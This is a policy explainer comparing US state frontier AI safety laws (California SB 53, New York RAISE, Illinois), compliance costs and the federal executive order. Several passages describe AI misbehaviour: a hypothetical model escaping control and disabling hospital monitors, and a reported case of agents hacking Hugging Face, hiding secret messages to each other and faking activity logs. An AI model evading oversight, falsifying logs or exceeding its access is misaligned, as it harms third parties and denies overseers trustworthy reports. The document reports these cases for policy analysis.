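| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| What companies must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus an audit report |
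| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Protection for employees who raise concerns | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in this law | Yes |
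| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for later violations |
| Offices in charge | Office of Emergency Services; only the attorney general can sue for penalties | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
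| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage under SB 53.

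A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must also explain how it manages risks from models it uses only internally.

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It can redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, but under SB 53 it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

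Unlike a pure disclosure law, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of danger, it risks a penalty by releasing one.

The company can rewrite that promise, though, and only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED reported that, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain limits.

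The penalties are also small for companies this large. At the rate Anthropic was earning in August 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. A public lawsuit over safety might worry a company more than the fine, particularly one about to sell shares. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

### How did New York and Illinois change the California model?

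New York passed a tougher bill than California's, and did so earlier, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that legislators amend it. She wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It repealed the December text and replaced it with one close to SB 53.

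New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports but has no audit requirement or employee protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must also file disclosure statements and help fund the office that oversees them, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on its rulemaking power. New York could therefore add detail without passing another statute, whereas California's emergency office can do so only on a narrow point about federal standards.

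Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes further. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's disclosure requirements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

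These rules address some conflicts of interest that the Accord does not, but a company with a weak framework could pass under either.

Starting January 1, 2027, Illinois will also prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems to say that incident reporting begins in 2028, but the Act gives that date only for the framework and the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says that the law takes effect in 2027 and that only certain obligations begin in 2028. A careful developer would therefore be ready to report incidents as soon as the law takes effect.

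Massachusetts may be the next state to enact an AI safety law. Its Senate passed AI rules on July 24, 2026, as part of a $575 million economic development package that then went to negotiations with the House, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The Senate proposal would require independent evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk every four months, and Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies about it (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). A House amendment used the title and definitions from California's law (Massachusetts Legislature, *Amendment #166 to H5562*). In late October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws.

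### How well do the laws protect employees who speak up?

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

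Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments left too few people with these rights. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee confirms that legislators removed contractors from coverage. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations but may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Still, "illusion" is too strong, since safety staff get real protection and are probably the most likely to learn of a problem.

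In Illinois, the law creates whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### What can't the states do under these laws?

No official in any of the three states is responsible for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The laws set no maximum level of risk and no test that a model must pass. A developer could publish an assessment showing that its model is quite dangerous and release the model the same day without violating SB 53, as long as its framework allowed the release.

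SB 53 does not let California order a model off the market. Illinois comes closest with its ban on operating without a disclosure statement. But the statement covers information such as the company's name, offices and owners, so the requirement is more like registering a business than licensing a drug.

Even the duty to report is narrow. A critical safety incident under the California and Illinois laws is one of four things:

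- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually leads to harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

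California legislators originally proposed a stricter law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments limited some categories of incidents to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### One incident, three states

Suppose a large developer operates in all three states and uses a new model to manage its own servers. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, its engineers learn that the model has escaped their control, broken into a hospital's network and switched off some monitors. A patient has suffered a serious injury as a result, and the model still has access to two other hospitals' networks.

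Because a loss of control has injured someone, this is a critical safety incident. The company's deadlines are:

- by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 7: tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or the FBI, because more patients are in imminent danger. All three states have this 24-hour rule;
- by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9: report to New York's office in the Department of Financial Services, and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois;
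- by Tuesday, March 21: report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The reports to California and Illinois must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description. California's reporting form also has a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company can correct or add to its reports later, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation before reporting.

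The company also can't wait until it is certain an incident has occurred. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, and New York has a similar rule (PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*). If the engineers had enough evidence on Saturday but spent the weekend confirming it, the company would have used two days of its 72 hours by Monday. In practice, it would probably write one report for the New York and Illinois deadline and send it to California as well. The section "How much does it cost to have different rules in different states?" covers whether such differences are expensive.

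The public may learn nothing at this stage, because all three states keep the reports confidential. California will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year. The California and Illinois laws also don't require the company to shut the model down or warn the other hospitals directly. The authorities it notifies within 24 hours could warn them, though, and a company that did nothing would risk a negligence suit.

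If the model had instead corrupted a wholesaler's database and caused $2 million in losses, as in the earlier example, nobody would have died or been injured, and the damage would be far below $1 billion. The company would not have to report the incident to any of the three states unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

### Where do these duties conflict with federal policy?

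Companies must obey these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them. The administration has encouraged companies to adopt many of the same safety measures voluntarily, so its main objection is to states making them compulsory. The federal and state approaches conflict more on some requirements than on others.

- Safety frameworks: under the Accord, companies are supposed to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, so on the federal view a framework is good practice but voluntary. The states add compulsory publication and a penalty for breaking the framework. Trump's December 2025 order objects to state laws that compel disclosure in ways that violate the First Amendment, which makes publication an obvious target.
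- False statements: SB 53 bans materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk. The administration can fairly call much of this unnecessary, because the FTC already punishes deceptive claims to consumers. It is less clear that federal consumer law covers a misleading claim about a model that is not on sale.
- Incident reports: the administration wants these too, but the Super Intelligence Force's planned system relies on cooperation, while the states set deadlines.
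- Audits: the Accord has companies hire outside auditors voluntarily. Illinois makes the audit compulsory and regulates the auditor's independence.
- Filings and fees: these are probably the hardest to reconcile with the administration's dislike of permits.
- Employee protection: federal officials could argue that general whistleblower laws are enough. This duty does nothing to delay a model's release, so the argument about losing to China hardly applies.

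The states have already offered a compromise on incident reports. California's emergency office can approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's reporting rules, and developers can then comply with those rules by following the federal standard. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, but New York still requires copies of the reports, and Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

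The administration could therefore replace at least California's reporting rules without going to Congress, if it published its own standard that was about as demanding and California approved it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The section "What would the proposed federal safety laws change, and who wants them?" covers the bills that would create federal duties directly.

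### Has anyone enforced the laws yet?

Only SB 53 is in force, and no penalties under it are publicly known. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because companies write their own frameworks, vague wording can make them hard to enforce.

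SB 53's reporting rule faced a larger test in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The law's fourth category of incident doesn't require an injury, although KQED reported that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. The law does exclude tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a kind of evaluation that KQED described as expressly excluded.

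In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving the developer, but California would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which OpenAI would surely dispute. The state's reading is defensible, but the new evidence gives the state good reason to reconsider it.

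Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but a reporting law that does not cover the most serious known incident of its first year is hard to defend. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is formally investigating the hack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

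States without a frontier safety law have investigated too. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its own subpoena on August 24, and Pennsylvania joined a coalition of states demanding answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). All of these cases followed a public disclosure by Hugging Face and OpenAI, which no state law had required OpenAI to make. The administration can still cite them as evidence that states don't need AI-specific laws to investigate an accident.

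OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called on California to strengthen SB 53. In December 2026, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill that would go well beyond reporting and put "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)).

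## How much does it cost to have different rules in different states?

The administration objects to both the number of state AI laws and their requirements. In March 2026, David Sacks complained that states were going "in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). Trump had already written that companies could not be expected to get fifty approvals.

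This complaint is about the cost of different rules, which is separate from the cost of strict rules. Suppose a company spends *F* to comply with one state's law and *d* for each additional state. In *n* states it pays *F* + (*n* − 1) × *d*. If every state had the same law, *d* would be little more than the cost of filing another form. If the laws had nothing in common, *d* would be about as large as *F*. A single federal law that was just as strict would save the company (*n* − 1) × *d*, but the company would still have to pay *F*.

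### How many state AI laws are there?

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, up from 99 the year before, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. Most of the 144 laws require nothing of the companies that develop AI or use it in their business:

- 67 deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio;
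- 28 put specific duties on private developers or users of AI;
- 27 contain no mandates at all, such as a law setting up a study group;
- 22 put duties only on government bodies.

MultiState counts broadly, including budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition in its totals. It also counts some proposals twice in its figure for bills introduced, because the two houses of New York's legislature often take up separate versions of the same bill.

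Even the 28 laws that bind companies are mostly narrow. When MultiState described each one in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), there were 26, and it classed only five as broad, including SB 53. One of the others requires food delivery apps in California to let customers reach a human.

Other organizations have also found few laws that bind companies. Hayden's memo for the Institute for Family Studies counts 33 such laws in 12 states among 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 in 14 states over the same years. For 2025 alone, the Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies, while the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 private-sector bills, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

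Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. But *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Brennen directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts data center laws separately.

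| What was counted | Period | Source | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 2025 | *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 1,208 |
| Private-sector AI bills introduced | 2025 | IAPP, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures | 589 |
| Bills that could affect private-sector AI | 2025 | Future of Privacy Forum | 210 |
| AI-related bills introduced | 2026 sessions | Engine | More than 1,500 |
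| AI laws enacted | 2025 | Brennen | 159 |
| AI-related laws enacted | 2025 | *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 144 |
| Laws with duties for private developers or users | 2025 | *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 28 |
| AI laws enacted | January 1 to July 1, 2026 | Brennen | 109 |

Sacks's figure of 1,200 is roughly right as a count of bills, but it doesn't measure what companies must do. About one bill in eight became law in 2025, by MultiState's count, and about one in 43 became a law with duties for private companies. A patchwork of state laws does exist, but through 2025 it covered 12 to 14 states.

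### Does any state require an approval?

None of the three frontier safety laws requires a company to get a state's approval before it releases a model. New York does require large developers to file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that oversees them. MultiState's summaries of the 26 laws from 2025 don't describe an approval requirement either. Those laws mostly require warnings or human review, or prohibit particular uses.

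States do require permission for some activities that involve AI. California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to operate driverless cars on public roads. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, which rules out a chatbot therapist. Alabama's Public Service Commission now reviews power contracts for very large electricity users such as data centers. But Brennen notes that Trump's December 2025 order lists data center infrastructure among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states, so the administration accepts some of the approvals that AI companies need.

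Trump's phrase "fifty approvals" would fit a system in which every state licensed AI models. No state has adopted one.

### What do the cost estimates measure?

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. The Common Sense Institute, a research group that promotes free enterprise, projected that the Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in economic output. Crenshaw cited the projection on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber also analyzed what comprehensive AI rules would cost if they applied nationwide.

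The projected losses are more than one percent of the jobs in Colorado, a very large effect for a law that mainly required companies to assess risks and inform people. They also depended on the Act taking effect, but Colorado replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect. Concern about cost extended beyond business groups. Governor Jared Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original Act, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*.

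Neither analysis is very informative about the patchwork, because the Colorado study covered one state's law and the Chamber asked what would happen if strict rules applied everywhere. Both are mainly about *F* in the formula. Also, no other state passed a law like Colorado's in 2025, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

California commissioned an estimate of what its privacy agency's proposed rules would cost businesses. The rules would require businesses to assess the risks of handling personal data and to let consumers opt out of some automated decisions. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* examines the estimate, which was produced by economists at a Berkeley consulting firm and California State University. They put the first-year cost to businesses at about $3.5 billion,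 including the cost of cybersecurity audits.

The agency's staff estimated that narrowing the rules cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision provisions from about $830 million to about $140 million, largely because they would apply to far fewer businesses. This estimate is more useful than Colorado's because it shows what drives the cost. A legislature can save businesses more by exempting small businesses or low-risk uses than by copying another state's wording.

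Industry groups warn that differing state laws are costly, but they have been cautious about estimating the cost. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, says that inconsistent state laws "can increase compliance costs" but gives no dollar amount. The App Association, which represents small developers, warns of "heavy costs" in a statement quoted by S&P Global but concedes that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

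### The experience with privacy and data breach laws

Writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that experience with other digital technologies has already shown a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Privacy law is the obvious test of that claim. California's general privacy law took effect in 2020, and Congress has never passed a national one. Nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws by the end of 2025, and the law firm FKKS (2026) reported that Oklahoma and Alabama had since joined them.

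In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include technology companies, estimated that if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws, businesses would pay between $98 billion and $112 billion a year to comply with the laws of states other than their own. Small businesses would pay more than $20 billion of that.

The real cost is probably much lower, because fewer than half the states have passed such laws and most of them borrowed heavily from Virginia's. FKKS described the patchwork in 2026 as "Bigger and the Same". But similar laws can diverge as states amend them. Connecticut has amended its privacy law repeatedly, and a company that complied with the original still has to check each new version.

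Data breach notification is closer to the reporting duties in the frontier AI laws. Since 2018 all fifty states have required companies to tell people when somebody steals their personal data, with different deadlines and definitions in different states. IBM's 2025 survey of breached organizations around the world found that a breach cost $4.44 million on average. Notification, including working out which rules applied, accounted for $390,000 of that. These averages cover many countries, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of differing state rules, but they suggest that even fifty sets of reporting rules add much less to a company's costs than the breach itself.

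### Small firms have the stronger complaint

Suppose a lender with $5 million in annual revenue operates in five states and screens loan applications with a model it bought from a supplier. Its lawyers charge $20,000 to work out what the first state requires and $15,000 for each of the other four. The lender pays $80,000, or 1.6 percent of its revenue, and would save $60,000 of that if all five states had the same rules. For a bank with $5 billion in revenue, the same bill would be 0.0016 percent of revenue.

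The lender can't leave compliance entirely to its supplier. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), most state AI laws put duties on both the business that uses a tool and the company that made it. A supplier can still reduce the cost by doing much of the legal work once for all its customers, but the lender needs to check that its contract covers this.

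Federal preemption might not simplify compliance. Epstein Becker Green gives the example of a business that uses AI to screen job applicants, write to patients and decide insurance coverage. That business may face three sets of rules, possibly all from the same state, because different laws cover employment, health care and insurance. A federal statute could keep those divisions.

Frontier developers spend more on compliance but can afford it more easily. If one employs 40 people at $500,000 each to comply with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and pays $10 million for the Illinois audit, it spends $30 million a year. That is less than 0.05 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026. A developer just above the $500 million threshold might well object, because it would be spending 6 percent of its revenue.

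If five of the 40 employees spend their time on separate filings and small differences in wording, $2.5 million of the $30 million comes from having three laws instead of one. A federal law with the same duties would save that amount. The developer would do some of the remaining work even without any state law, since the Accord already calls for outside audits and internal standards.

### Do the frontier laws conflict?

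Two laws conflict if a company can't obey one without breaking the other. None of the main differences between the three frontier laws creates such a conflict. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline, and California doesn't prohibit the audit that Illinois requires.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as a "coherent compliance regime" with shared scope, definitions and core duties. It predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with Europe's privacy law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared these laws with other state bills and international rules. All of them included safety frameworks, risk assessment,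 risk mitigation and publication, but they differed on matters such as outside evaluation.

A developer that meets the strictest state's standard satisfies most of the other states' substantive requirements, but a report to New York doesn't count as a report to Illinois, and each state has its own forms. The state laws let developers substitute an approved federal standard, but not another state's. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a developer would file a declaration that it was relying on the federal standard, and breaking that standard would then violate state law. California and New York limit the substitution to incident reports, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits.

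States could reduce the duplication themselves. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that they exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If the states also agreed on one form, a developer could report each incident just once.

Chatbot laws differ more between states. In the first half of 2026, fourteen states, eight controlled by Republicans and six by Democrats, passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Brennen found that most of these laws build on California's and New York's, but that those with Republican support more often require strong age checks and parental supervision. A company could apply the strictest age check everywhere, but adults would then have to prove their age even in states whose legislators had decided against requiring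 it.

### Should one state's experiment reach everyone?

That problem is part of a broader argument for uniform rules. A post on the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation compares AI models with pork, which California regulates by setting standards for the pens in which farmers keep pigs. A farmer can build some new pens for the California market. But an AI developer can't afford fifty training runs, so any change it makes to satisfy one state reaches users in all the others. People in Ohio would live with a rule made by legislators they can't vote out. (The section "Can the federal government override state AI laws without Congress?" covers how courts treat such burdens.)

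The argument would be strong against a law that dictated how companies train their models, but it is much weaker against current frontier AI laws. A company can publish a safety framework, report an accident or hire an auditor without training a second model. If a framework leads the company to make its model safer, people in other states get the safer model too, though they may also lose some features or wait longer for it.

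The classic argument for letting states differ comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". State AI laws have provided some useful lessons. Colorado passed a broad law, then narrowed it before it took effect. California's reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face hack, at least in the state's own reading, and anyone drafting a federal rule can now avoid the same gap. CSIS found that the heaviest proposals failed while more modest ones became law, and it recommends that Congress learn from both. Ziosi and colleagues also see California's law as a source of evidence for federal policy.

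But Brandeis's condition fits frontier AI badly, because other states can't easily stay out of an experiment that changes a product they all use. The case for state laws also has an internal tension. As Illinois and New York copy California more closely, the laws cost less to follow, but people learn less by comparing them.

The states' own research also has limits. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 had published reports. The reports emphasized benefits over risks and tended to discuss risks briefly and vaguely. A legislature that relied on such a report would have a poor basis for designing an experiment.

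There is currently no binding federal safety rule to replace these state laws. Blocking them before Congress writes one would save developers the cost of duplicate filings, but it would also remove the duty to report incidents. The American Enterprise Institute, which is generally skeptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes this quickly.

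The case for a national rule would become stronger if states went beyond transparency requirements, as California's proposed "speed limits" on AI development would. A developer can't train the same model slowly for Californians and quickly for everyone else, so California would in effect set the pace for the whole country.

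## How does the December 2025 executive order try to stop state laws, and has it worked?

A president can't repeal a state law, so the December 2025 order tells federal agencies to make AI laws risky or expensive for the states that pass them. It directs the agencies to sue states, withhold broadband money and write federal standards that might override state rules. A year later, most of this was late or had not happened, and states were still passing AI laws, including a frontier safety law in Illinois. The White House had more success with informal pressure on Republican legislators. In Utah, a bill much like California's failed after the White House sent a one-sentence memo against it.

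### What does the order tell each agency to do?

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, sets a policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Most of its other provisions apply to state laws that conflict with this policy, so their reach depends on the meaning of "minimally burdensome", which the order never defines. An official could consider a requirement to publish a safety plan either minor or onerous, so a state can't tell from the text whether its law is a target.

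| Section | Tool | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department lawsuits against state AI laws | Task force by January 10, 2026 | Task force set up in January; the department has gone to court over Colorado's law |
| 4 | Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| 5(a) | Loss of some remaining BEAD broadband money for listed states | Notice of the conditions by March 11, 2026 | No sign of the notice, or of any state losing money |
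| 5(b) | Conditions on other discretionary federal grants | None | No sign of any state losing a grant |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | The 90 days have apparently not started |
| 7 | FTC statement on state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, not yet final |
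| 8 | Recommended legislation for Congress | None | White House sent recommendations on March 20 |

The order directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". The section "Can the federal government override state AI laws without Congress?" discusses whether the law allows agencies to do what the order directs.

### Which laws has the AI Litigation Task Force challenged?

The Justice Department established the task force in a memo dated January 9, one day before the deadline, according to S&P Global. Under the order, the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The order suggests arguing that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them.

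The order also allows challenges to laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment" (Ropes & Gray, 2026). LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, reads this as letting the Justice Department use any other legal basis it can come up with. The attorney general can choose which laws to challenge, but the department must still convince a court that they are unlawful.

Another law firm, Baker Botts, expected the Commerce Department to identify laws before the Justice Department challenged them. The order is less strict about this sequence, since the task force may challenge the laws on the Commerce list "if appropriate" and White House advisers are to suggest other laws.

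The Justice Department went to court over Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order names, without waiting for a list and before the state replaced that law in May 2026 (see "What happened when the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law?"). A June Associated Press story carried by ABC News overlooked this case when it said the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state's AI law. There is still no public sign of a federal lawsuit against any of the three frontier safety laws, although SB 53 has been in force for almost a year.

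### Did the Commerce Department publish its list?

The order apparently has not worked. S&P Global reported that the Commerce Department was expected to publish its evaluation by March 11 and that the task force would use it as a guide. No published version had been found by early December.

The evidence that no official list of condemned state laws exists is indirect but fairly good. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws. It included an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but no such list. The list would have been at least as newsworthy as these. It would also have started the FCC's 90 days and shown states whether they could lose broadband money.

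So the federal government has not publicly labeled any state law "onerous" under this process, and that includes SB 53. The department would have grounds to include it, though. The order requires the list to cover at least two kinds of law:

- laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs;
- laws that "may compel" AI companies to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

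SB 53 does not tell companies what their models should say, so the first description doesn't fit it. The second might, because the law makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Since the order says "may compel", the department would not need a court ruling that SB 53 was unconstitutional, or even to be sure that it was. The order also lets the department use the same document to list state laws that promote innovation.

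The missing list both helps and hurts the administration's campaign. States can't easily challenge the listing of their laws before it happens, and a legislature considering a new AI bill has to guess whether it would be listed. But a vague threat also becomes less frightening the longer nothing happens. The two provisions that depend directly on the list, which cover broadband money and the FCC, can't work as written until the department publishes it.

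### How much broadband money could states lose?

In 2021, Congress funded the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program to bring fast internet to homes and businesses without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. Under Trump, the agency told states to favor the cheapest technology instead of fiber-optic cable. That left roughly $21 billion after the first round of proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

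The order makes states with listed AI laws ineligible only for the "non-deployment" part of this money, which pays for things other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allows. At NTIA's listening sessions in spring 2026, participants suggested spending these funds on digital literacy, devices and making service affordable. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, wants some of it for precision farming technology.

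The $21 billion is therefore an upper limit on what states could lose. If the agency divided it equally among the 56 states and territories in the program, each would get $375 million, though actual shares would vary a lot. For a governor who expected that much and saw a one in five chance of losing it over an AI law, the expected loss would be $75 million. That is a lot of money for a state broadband office, but not for California, whose annual budget is more than $300 billion.

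NTIA has repeatedly put off saying how states may use the non-deployment money:

- On June 30, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer", as Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported.
- On September 3, the agency announced a new round of grants to build networks in places that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance".
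- The next day, it said that this guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*.
- On September 30, six senators from both parties pressed the agency to release it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).
- In early November, states received lists of places that might qualify for the new building round. Neenan (2026), in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, described this as the start of a nine-month process.

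NTIA did not say in September how much of the $21 billion the new round would use. Any money it spends on building networks can no longer be withheld under the order's AI condition.

There is no public evidence that any state has lost BEAD money because of an AI law. NTIA had already approved the building proposals from California and Illinois, but its dashboard showed in early September that they were still waiting for approval from NIST. Both states have frontier safety laws, but nothing connects the wait to those laws.

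Every state has had to wait for the non-deployment money, whether or not it regulates AI. This makes the condition hard to use as pressure on the states that do. The senators asking for the money include Republicans from Nebraska, Kansas, Maine and Louisiana, and a long dispute over which AI laws disqualify a state could hold up funds that their voters want. The condition is also less likely to change states' behavior because, a year after the order, they did not know what they would lose, when, or for which law.

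Section 5(b) could eventually matter more. It tells all federal agencies to work out whether they can attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants, which officials have some freedom to award. A state that already has a conflicting AI law could keep it and still get the money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. This would give a governor who dislikes an AI law an easy way to suspend it without asking the legislature for a repeal. But the agencies have no deadline, and in June the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state.

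### What have the FTC and FCC done?

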